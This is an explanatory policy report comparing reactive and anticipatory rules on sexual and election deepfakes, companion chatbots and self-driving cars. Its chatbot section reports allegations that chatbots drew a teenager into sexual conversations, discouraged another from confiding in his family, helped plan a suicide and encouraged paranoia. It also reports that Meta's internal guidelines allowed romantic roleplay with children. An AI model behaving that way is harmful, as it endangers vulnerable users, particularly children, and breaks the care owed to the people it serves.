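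Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations into X under existing laws on online platforms, and EU legislators later added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes to the AI Act. Britain had already made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime. Parliament had also made creating them a crime in June 2025, but ministers did not issue the order bringing that offence into force until early February 2026, about a month after the scandal began.

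British ministers have since announced further rules. Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, report plans from September to make apps used by children block nudity and to make devices stop children from taking or viewing nude images. Ofcom now also recommends "hash matching", which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abusive images. This helps platforms find copies of those images, but not newly generated ones.

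Minnesota's law targets the tools used to make sexual deepfakes. The bill dated from 2025, after a man used Facebook photos of a group of women he knew to make fake nudes. Prosecutors could not charge him because there was no sign that he had shared them. Legislators therefore wrote a ban on letting users create such images at all. It passed in May 2026 by 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

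xAI sued days before the ban took effect on 1 August. A district judge refused to suspend it, partly because the company had waited almost three months. xAI had meanwhile changed Grok in the state, as Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the ban on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). No court has yet decided whether it is constitutional.

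| Rule on sexual deepfakes | Began to apply | Time since the first face-swapped videos | Time since the event that prompted or hastened it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia, sharing | July 2019 | About 1.5 years | No single event |
| South Korea, making for distribution | June 2020 | 2.5 years | Several months |
| South Korea, making, keeping and watching | October 2024 | Almost 7 years | Under 2 months |
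| United States, publishing | May 2025 | 7.5 years | 19 months |
| Britain, creating | February 2026 | About 8 years | About 1 month |
| United States, removal within 48 hours | May 2026 | 8.5 years | 31 months |
| Minnesota, offering the tools | August 2026, on hold since October | Over 8.5 years | About 7 months after the Grok images |

The last two columns measure different things. Governments took years to treat the practice as urgent, but some acted within weeks of a scandal, especially where an offence already existed in law.

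### Election laws and the New Hampshire robocall

Texas passed the first state law on election deepfakes in 2019, before any incident had prompted one. The law, *S.B. No. 751*, made it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. TribTalk's *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019) predicted that the law would fail in court because the Supreme Court protects even deliberate lies. According to the Federalist Society, Texas's highest criminal court later struck down a neighbouring provision on campaign messages that misstate who sent them. That ruling did not cover the deepfake offence, though similar objections would apply to it.

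More than four years later, on 21 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call came two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary and told them to save their vote for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had ordered it and paid a magician $150 to make the recording with an AI voice tool. Texas had not foreseen this form of harm. Its offence covers only video, so it would not have applied to a call like this.

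The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded 18 days later, ruling on 8 February that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act generally requires callers to get a person's consent before using such a voice. The FCC had started an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, so it had already done part of the work. The ruling applies regardless of whether a message is true or political, so it avoids most of the free-speech problems of a deepfake law.

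The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million under another old rule, because he had falsified the number that appeared on voters' phones. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

California passed two more election laws in September 2024. AB 2839 banned distributing deceptive media about candidates, election officials or voting equipment around an election if the media was reasonably likely to cause certain harms, such as hurting a candidate's prospects. It allowed parody only with a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such material and to give Californians a way to report it (Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*).

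AB 2839 is hard to classify as a whole. Its opening findings describe hypothetical fakes, such as an image of a candidate taking a bribe and a recording of a governor's voice sending voters to the wrong place. But legislators introduced the bill weeks after the New Hampshire call, which they also cited. The provisions on deceiving people about voting are therefore at least partly a response to that call, while those on a candidate's reputation are based mostly on forecasts.

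### What the courts did

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr. Reagan", sued at once, and a judge suspended AB 2839 about two weeks after the governor signed it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down. Judge John Mendez accepted that political deepfakes endanger elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state also had to show that no less restrictive measure would work, and it could not.

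Mendez had ruled against AB 2655 earlier that month without deciding the free-speech question. He relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Courthouse News reported that his ruling from the bench covered only X and the video platform Rumble. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any provider that Section 230 protects, but the state has appealed.

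A federal judge struck down Hawaii's 2024 law in January 2026. The law had banned spreading deceptive election media in "reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The judge found it vague, among other reasons, because the crime depended on a speaker's own estimate of a risk, according to the ruling reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). In September, another federal judge stopped Montana from applying its 2025 law to a political committee that had added pride flags and pronouns to photos of candidates on flyers. That order protects only the people who sued, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

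The election half of Minnesota's 2023 act is still in force, mostly for procedural reasons. An appeals court refused to suspend it because a legislator who objected had waited 16 months to request a suspension (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)). X could not bring its Section 230 claim because it had not shown that it was likely to violate the law, and a violation requires intent to influence an election (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

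### Why sexual-image laws have an easier time

American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. Sexual-image laws also restrict speech because of its content, but the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate photographs without consent, mainly because those laws protect privacy. That reasoning fits deepfakes imperfectly, because a deepfake reveals no private fact. However, a candidate can answer a fake video with the truth, while a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her gains little by explaining that it is fake. Both Mendez and the Hawaii judge listed fact-checking and public education among the alternatives to banning election deepfakes.

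Whether Section 230 blocks a removal duty depends more on who wrote the rule than on its subject. Congress can impose such a duty on platforms because it can make exceptions to its own statute, which a state cannot do. If California had written the 48-hour duty for sexual images, platforms could have raised the same defence that defeated AB 2655.

The laws also differ in how closely they are tied to an injured person. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, only the person shown, or someone acting for them, can request removal, and a crime against an adult requires harm or an intent to cause it. AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive post sue over it. Mendez called the harm it addressed "speculative and prophylactic rather than remedial or concrete", and contrasted it with defamation and fraud, which usually require a real injury. He objected to punishing speech before it hurts anyone, regardless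 of what prompted legislators to write the law. That objection is a serious obstacle to preventive rules about speech, because preventing harm usually means acting when it is only likely.

### Timing or subject matter

AB 2839 followed an incident and failed anyway, so writing a law after an incident does not guarantee its success. Mendez suggested that California could instead ban false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or speech that actually interferes with voters. A law based closely on the New Hampshire call might have looked like that, but legislators used the call to justify a much broader law.

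Minnesota banned nudification tools after people had been victimized, and the ban had almost unanimous support, but it is on hold. Masnick (2026), who writes the technology blog Techdirt, considers the tools indefensible but the ban badly drafted and far too broad. The ban applies when someone makes an image, even if nobody else sees it, so the state cannot as easily justify it by pointing to the injury that publication causes.

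An older American law more clearly separates the subject of an image from the injury to a real person. In 1996, Congress extended the ban on child pornography to computer-generated images that only appeared to show children, largely in anticipation of what software would soon be able to do. The Supreme Court struck that part down in 2002 because producing such images involved no real child. A companion clause on pictures altered to show an identifiable child was not part of the challenge and stayed in force. Both clauses dealt with sexual images, but only the companion clause required a real person who could be harmed.

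South Korea's early election rule has lasted. In December 2023, before any deepfake had seriously disrupted a national election there, the country banned election deepfakes for the 90 days before a vote. The election commission found 129 violations in the first few weeks of the ban and enforced it again in the 2025 presidential election. The California and Hawaii laws therefore probably lost in court more because of American free-speech law than because they were written early.

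Timing still seems to affect how laws are drafted. The school cases showed Congress that victims could request the removal of images and that removal took too long, and the Telegram cases exposed a loophole for South Korea to close. There is no good comparison with a ban written before anyone had made a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult, because the harm appeared almost as soon as the technology did.

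## Companion chatbots: laws passed after deaths

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, partner or confidant. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in its companion chatbot Replika, which could not run without that data. The press had not yet linked any death to a companion chatbot.

Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an order on the chatbot app Replika, cited journalists' tests in which the app failed to screen out children and gave them "utterly inappropriate" replies. Officials found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were underage. The Garante added that an app sold as a way to improve people's mood could increase the risk to vulnerable users. The order did not identify a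 child who had been harmed.

The Garante could act quickly because it relied on the GDPR. Luka could not use a contract to justify processing children's data, because children cannot make such a contract under Italian law. That reasoning supports requiring age checks and clearer privacy notices, but not limiting what a chatbot may say to a lonely person. The Garante conditionally lifted the restriction in June 2023. It fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, when Replika's age checks still had several faults, according to *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board. Luka challenged the fine in court.

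Legislators did little in response to the warning. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act but added no special rules for companion apps. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on another app. American states did not require safeguards for companion chatbots until 2025.

### The deaths that lawmakers cited

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the platform Character.AI, including one based on a television character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the platform's owner and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed its product to make children dependent on it, that chatbots had drawn her son into sexual conversations, and that this had led to his death. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The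 companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Both sides accept that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

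The chatbots' role in these deaths is disputed, and suicide seldom has a single cause. Laws based on these cases still count as reactive because legislators cited the deaths and acted on the families' accounts of them.

A third event in 2025 involved no death. In August, journalists published internal Meta documents that allowed the company's chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's statement *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The statement announced a letter in which 44 attorneys general warned a dozen AI companies to stop harming children.

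### From reminders to limits on design

New York passed the first state law requiring safeguards for AI companions in its May 2025 budget, and the law took effect on 5 November, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. Companies must look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to a crisis service. They must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, according to WSHU (2025). Fines go into a suicide prevention fund. The law came after Garcia's lawsuit but before the public knew of Raine's death. It was probably a response to incidents, because it focuses so closely on suicide, but a sponsor's statement would be stronger evidence.

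California's SB 243 followed in October 2025. It was more likely a response to Setzer's death than to Raine's, though some accounts link it to Raine's. Garcia campaigned for the bill with its sponsor, State Senator Steve Padilla, and Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* dates its introduction to January 2025, three months before Raine died. The Raine case and the Meta documents later brought the bill much more attention.

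SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. Companies must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and for referring users to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Legislators had removed independent audits and a ban on addictive rewards from earlier versions of the bill. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would in effect bar minors from using chatbots.

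Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which has much of the strictness that legislators had given up in 2025. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that admit children to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to reduce the risks they find. By default, a child's account must have these settings, which only a parent can change:

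- no memory of earlier conversations, with some flexibility from the age of 16;
- no push notifications;
- at most one hour in a single session;
- at most two hours a day on all of the company's companion chatbots.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from engaging in 14 kinds of behaviour toward children, several of which closely match the cases. A chatbot may not discourage a child from telling an adult about a safety concern, as Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did, or express romantic interest in a child, as Meta's documents allowed. A company that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years, so that the family can still obtain them.

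The memory rule also reflects OpenAI's acknowledgment in August 2025, after Raine's death, that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. SB 1119 requires companies that want to turn on memory by default for older teenagers to guard against the "degradation" of their safety measures, for example by limiting conversation length. Legislators could hardly have written that clause in 2023, when the Garante was worried mainly about missing age checks.

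The transition is less carefully drafted. SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special duties for minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements begin on 1 July. On a literal reading, California will for those six months have no companion-chatbot rule against sexually explicit content for minors, although other laws will still apply.

New York's second law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates chatbot design in more detail. It is reactive because a sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said lawmakers had to prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Some are obvious dangers, such as promoting suicide or telling a child to keep conversations secret. Others concern how the chatbot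 talks to the user. It may not claim human emotions, flatter the user, present an output as its personal opinion, or ask about the user's feelings unless the user has raised them. It also may not use personal information from an earlier session.

| | New York, 2025 | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
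| Users protected | Everyone | Everyone, with extra duties for known minors | Children, and all users if the company does not determine ages | Children, and anyone who has not passed an age check |
| Main duties | Reminders and crisis referral | Reminders, crisis referral, limits on sexual content for minors | Risk assessments, time and memory limits, parental controls, audits | No "unsafe" features |
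| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Public prosecutors, injured children and their parents | Attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $15,000 a day | Damages only | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation |

Other states mostly stayed closer to the 2025 model. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve states' laws from before New York's second act. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a crisis procedure, and ten add protections for minors. Connecticut's law is unusual because, like the bill Newsom vetoed, it forbids companies to offer minors a companion that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's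 *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

### Eight states sue OpenAI

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts under their general consumer protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. They also cite the company's runaway agents. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. No court has ruled on the allegations, all of which may concern events before OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

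Three of the eight states (Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) had already passed companion laws, but those laws do not take effect until 2027. Officials turned to a general law because it already applied, as happened after the Hugging Face breach. Enforcing a general law can lead a company to change its products as well as pay damages. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media for $18 billion and agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

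### China's rules on humanlike services

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on humanlike AI services on 27 December 2025 and appears to have issued the final rules in April 2026, with effect from July. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. It mentioned no victim or incident, so its wording does not show whether the regulator was responding to one, although the American deaths were well known by then.

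The draft went further on crises than the American laws. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, it required a human employee to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It also required companies to watch for signs of dependence in users of any age, remind users to pause after two hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

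Having a person assess a crisis can work better than sending an automatic message, but only if the company employs enough trained staff. The duty to monitor emotions also requires companies to collect very sensitive information about their users. The same Chinese draft banned content that endangers national security, so users in China have particular reason to worry about who else might read this information.

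### Which chatbots and which users

Adam Raine, for whom Adam's Law is named, used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. A law limited to apps marketed as companions would therefore not cover his case. New York's 2025 law covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained relationship, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the law doesn't apply to its product.

California defines companion chatbots by what they can do, covering systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. New York's 2026 definition is wider, covering any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language. It exempts customer service and technical or research tools only if they cannot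 discuss anything else, so it covers a homework assistant that will also talk about a student's parents.

The newer laws protect adults much less than children. California's crisis procedure under SB 243 covers everyone, but the limits on time, memory and flattery are for children. Adults can be just as isolated, and three of the four people whose deaths led to a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 were adults. Legislators probably concentrated on children because the best-known victims were children and because courts give states more freedom to protect children.

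The rules affect adults in another way, because companies must find out which users are children. In California, the phone's operating system can pass on the user's age group. Where it cannot, as in many web browsers, companies must use another method, and draft state regulations would not let them rely on users stating their own age. A company can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's protections. It can also exclude children, which exempts it from most of SB 1119. Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025.

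### Do the required measures work?

The best-known cases already had some form of the two measures common to all the state laws. Character.AI displayed a notice above its chats that everything the characters said was made up, and *The New York Times* reported that Setzer knew his companion was not a real person. Raine received crisis referrals, according to OpenAI, and kept talking to ChatGPT. These two cases cannot show how many other people such messages helped, but they suggest that the 2025 laws would probably have changed little for either boy, which is a serious weakness in laws passed because of such deaths.

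The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after OpenAI launched its teen version. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and received no parental alerts. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual roleplay. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stricter rules, and its tests did not measure whether any child was hurt.

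SB 1119 might not fix this. A company must act on an imminent threat only once it "determines" that the threat exists, so the duty may never apply if its software misses the signs. Even when it does identify a threat, the company can give the child direct access to a crisis line instead of telling a parent. This option makes sense because some children are in danger from their parents, but it means parents cannot count on an alert.

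The time limits are largely guesses, since legislators had no trial showing that two hours a day is safer than three. The limits also apply to each company separately, so a child can move to a competitor's chatbot. Turning off memory is easier to justify, because it makes an attachment harder to sustain and keeps old conversations from weakening the safeguards. But it also makes the chatbot less useful for schoolwork.

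Better evidence will come slowly. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report their crisis referrals to the state of California. The first audits under SB 1119 are due by 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. SB 53 has the same revenue threshold, but in SB 1119 it probably exempts most specialised companion apps.

### Objections from industry and on free speech

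Technology and business groups opposed New York's 2026 law. One difficulty is deciding what it forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which studies data protection, said in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) that several categories are broad or undefined, and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 15-year-old asks which of her two poems is better, a chatbot that answers "I prefer the second" has arguably expressed a personal opinion, while one that praises both may be flattering her. The attorney general can clarify the terms through regulations, but companies had only 65 days between the law's signing and its effective date.

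Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Its supporters can answer that narrow bans are easy to evade. If New York banned only encouraging suicide, a company could still build a chatbot that made a child emotionally dependent on it. But this concern about dependence supports a ban on simulated friendship much better than a ban on every opinion.

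Age checks raise a privacy objection because adults may have to submit a document or a photo of their face to use an ordinary assistant. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or preserves anonymity. Companies must also generally delete the information immediately. These safeguards are useful, but users will have to trust companies to follow them.

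The free-speech objection is stronger. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred the sale of violent video games to minors, partly because the state could not prove that the games caused harm. A company could argue that a ban on opinions or flattery also restricts speech because of its content, and that the evidence of harm is mostly unproved allegations.

States can answer free-speech challenges in two main ways. They can argue that they are regulating a product's design, as they would a toy's. In Garcia's case, the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but the case settled before a higher court could consider the question. States can also cite a 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld age checks for pornographic websites. That decision supports the rules on sexual content better than the other rules,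 because minors have a right to most speech but not to pornography.

California's law is probably easier to defend than New York's. Its default settings restrict notifications, memory and time whatever the conversation is about, and parents can change them. Its ban on "excessive" flattery is open to the same objection as New York's law, but a court could strike down that clause and leave the rest in force.

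## Self-driving cars: permits in advance, crash reporting after crashes

The laws on companion chatbots are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent injuries. American states have regulated self-driving cars since 2011, the longest record of AI rules aimed at physical harm. France's 1978 limit on automated decisions is older, but nobody can count the unfair decisions it prevented. Car crashes are easier to record because each has a date and a place, and often a police report. Some regulators can also suspend a company's permission to operate, so their response to an incident is easy to trace.

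### What early lawmakers expected to go wrong

Nevada passed the first self-driving car law in June 2011, by 36 votes to 6 in the Assembly and 20 to 1 in the Senate. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law*, knew of no existing law that prohibited driverless cars. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun*, legislators acted at the request of Google, which the law would regulate, and other states followed because they hoped for economic benefits. Nobody had recorded an injury caused by a self-driving car on a public road, so the law is anticipatory.

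Nevada Legislature's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013) contains the original instructions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had to set minimum safety standards, insurance requirements and restricted test areas. Under Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012), a company that wanted to test cars had to:

- show that its cars had already driven 10,000 miles in autonomous mode;
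- provide a bond or deposit of $1 million to $3 million, depending on the number of cars;
- put two trained people in each car, one of them able to take full control;
- store the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision;
- report accidents and traffic citations within ten business days.

The main problem the drafters expected was that the software would fail and a person would have to take over. They excluded driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which a human has to supervise constantly. Those systems later became the main concern of federal investigators.

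*Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017) reports that 21 states had passed laws on autonomous vehicles by November 2017. Nevada loosened its law that year to attract the industry, allowing fully autonomous cars that could stop themselves safely after a failure. Under the amended law (Nevada Legislature, *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes*, 2020), the DMV's rules on registration and driver training may not "unreasonably impede" testing. The DMV repealed part of the 2012 testing rules in March 2019 (Nevada DMV, *Nevada Administrative Code*).

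Germany focused more on the handover of control between driver and car. Its 2017 law lets drivers turn their attention away from the road while an automated system drives, as long as they can take over promptly. The car must record each change of control so a court can later establish whether the person or the system was driving. A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off remotely and approve unusual manoeuvres. If the car cannot avoid endangering someone's life, its software may not choose between people based on age or other personal characteristics.

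Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of May 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind an authorised car is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for its driving. The act provides for official incident inspectors and makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify important safety information. In 2025, the government expected the whole act to be in force in the second half of 2027.

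The 2017 German law is anticipatory. The two later laws are harder to classify because they came after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

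The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid a collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Only the operator was left to brake hard, and she was looking down, streaming a television show on her phone.

Before the Tempe crash, Uber had reduced the operators in each test car from two to one. Nevada's 2012 regulation required two people to watch for faults, so its drafters had foreseen one of the weaknesses in Tempe without an accident to study. Arizona had no such rule and did not require companies to apply for permission to test. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that officials had collected no safety information from the companies. Uber's test cars had been in 37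 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, most of them minor.

In December 2016, California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber then sent its cars to Arizona.

Eight days after Herzberg's death, Arizona's governor ordered Uber to suspend its testing, but the state had still not set up an approval process for testing by November 2019. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. It recommended that companies submit a plan before testing that covers how they will prevent crashes and manage inattentive operators.

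Uber changed more than Arizona did. The company put a second person back in each car, stopped suppressing emergency braking, and programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

### The federal order to report crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had been reluctant to regulate automated driving because it feared slowing the adoption of technology that might save lives (Krisher, 2021, *U.S. agency orders automated vehicle makers to report crashes*). Since June 2016, however, it had sent special teams to investigate 31 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla's Autopilot was involved in 25 of them, with ten reported deaths.

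In June 2021, NHTSA ordered 108 companies to report such crashes, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021). In *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the agency named no crash and wrote that the search for defects should not "wait for injuries or deaths to occur". The order is probably reactive, although its wording alone would suggest an anticipatory rule, because NHTSA had already spent five years investigating crashes of this kind.

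The agency used powers it already had under federal car-safety law, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. Companies must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This stops them from leaving out crashes in which the software returned control to the driver just before impact.

NHTSA has changed the thresholds twice. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the first substantive change, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the second.

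| Crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days; a pedestrian or cyclist counts only if struck |
| Only an air bag deployed | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Only a vehicle towed away | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for self-driving systems; no report for driver assistance |
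| Other crashes of self-driving systems | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car crashed alone or struck something |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains why the agency dropped the one-day reporting deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often did not begin its follow-up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the most serious crashes. NHTSA estimates that yearly paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

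Dropping the one-day deadline seems sensible, but the tow-away change loses useful information. If a car on driver assistance hits a barrier and has to be towed, the company doesn't have to report the crash unless an air bag deployed, someone went to hospital or the crash met another remaining condition. Even so, the order covers far more events than the frontier-model laws, under which most kinds of incident count only if someone is injured or killed.

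### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met with California's DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the staff had shown it a video ending at the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging aloud.

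The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation. The suspension covered deployment and testing without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly committee paper. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million and to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

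The case exposed a weakness in the permit system, because the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence against the company. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on changes to the law, had foreseen this problem. In January 2022, 21 months before the crash, they proposed making it an offence to withhold safety information.

California's DMV also lacked a clear power to impose a smaller penalty. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the department restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. Before commercial service, companies must now test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000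 without one. They must also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that the car and its operation are safe.

Under the same rules, emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. The DMV named no incident in its announcement, but San Francisco's fire department had complained about robotaxis obstructing its crews, so this requirement was probably a response to such incidents.

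### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. That month, the DMV greatly enlarged the area where Waymo could operate, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo stopped the freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had driven into closed construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents and reports a recall of about 4,000 cars. The rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

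Three Waymo cars then entered an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways.

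The DMV said it barred Waymo from California freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban covers both passenger rides and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo said the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides outside California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

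The DMV acted on near misses, before a Waymo car hit a road worker. This was probably easier because the order was narrow and let Waymo keep driving on city streets. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service has more reason to wait for an injury. The public did not learn of the order until 17 November, six days after it took effect.

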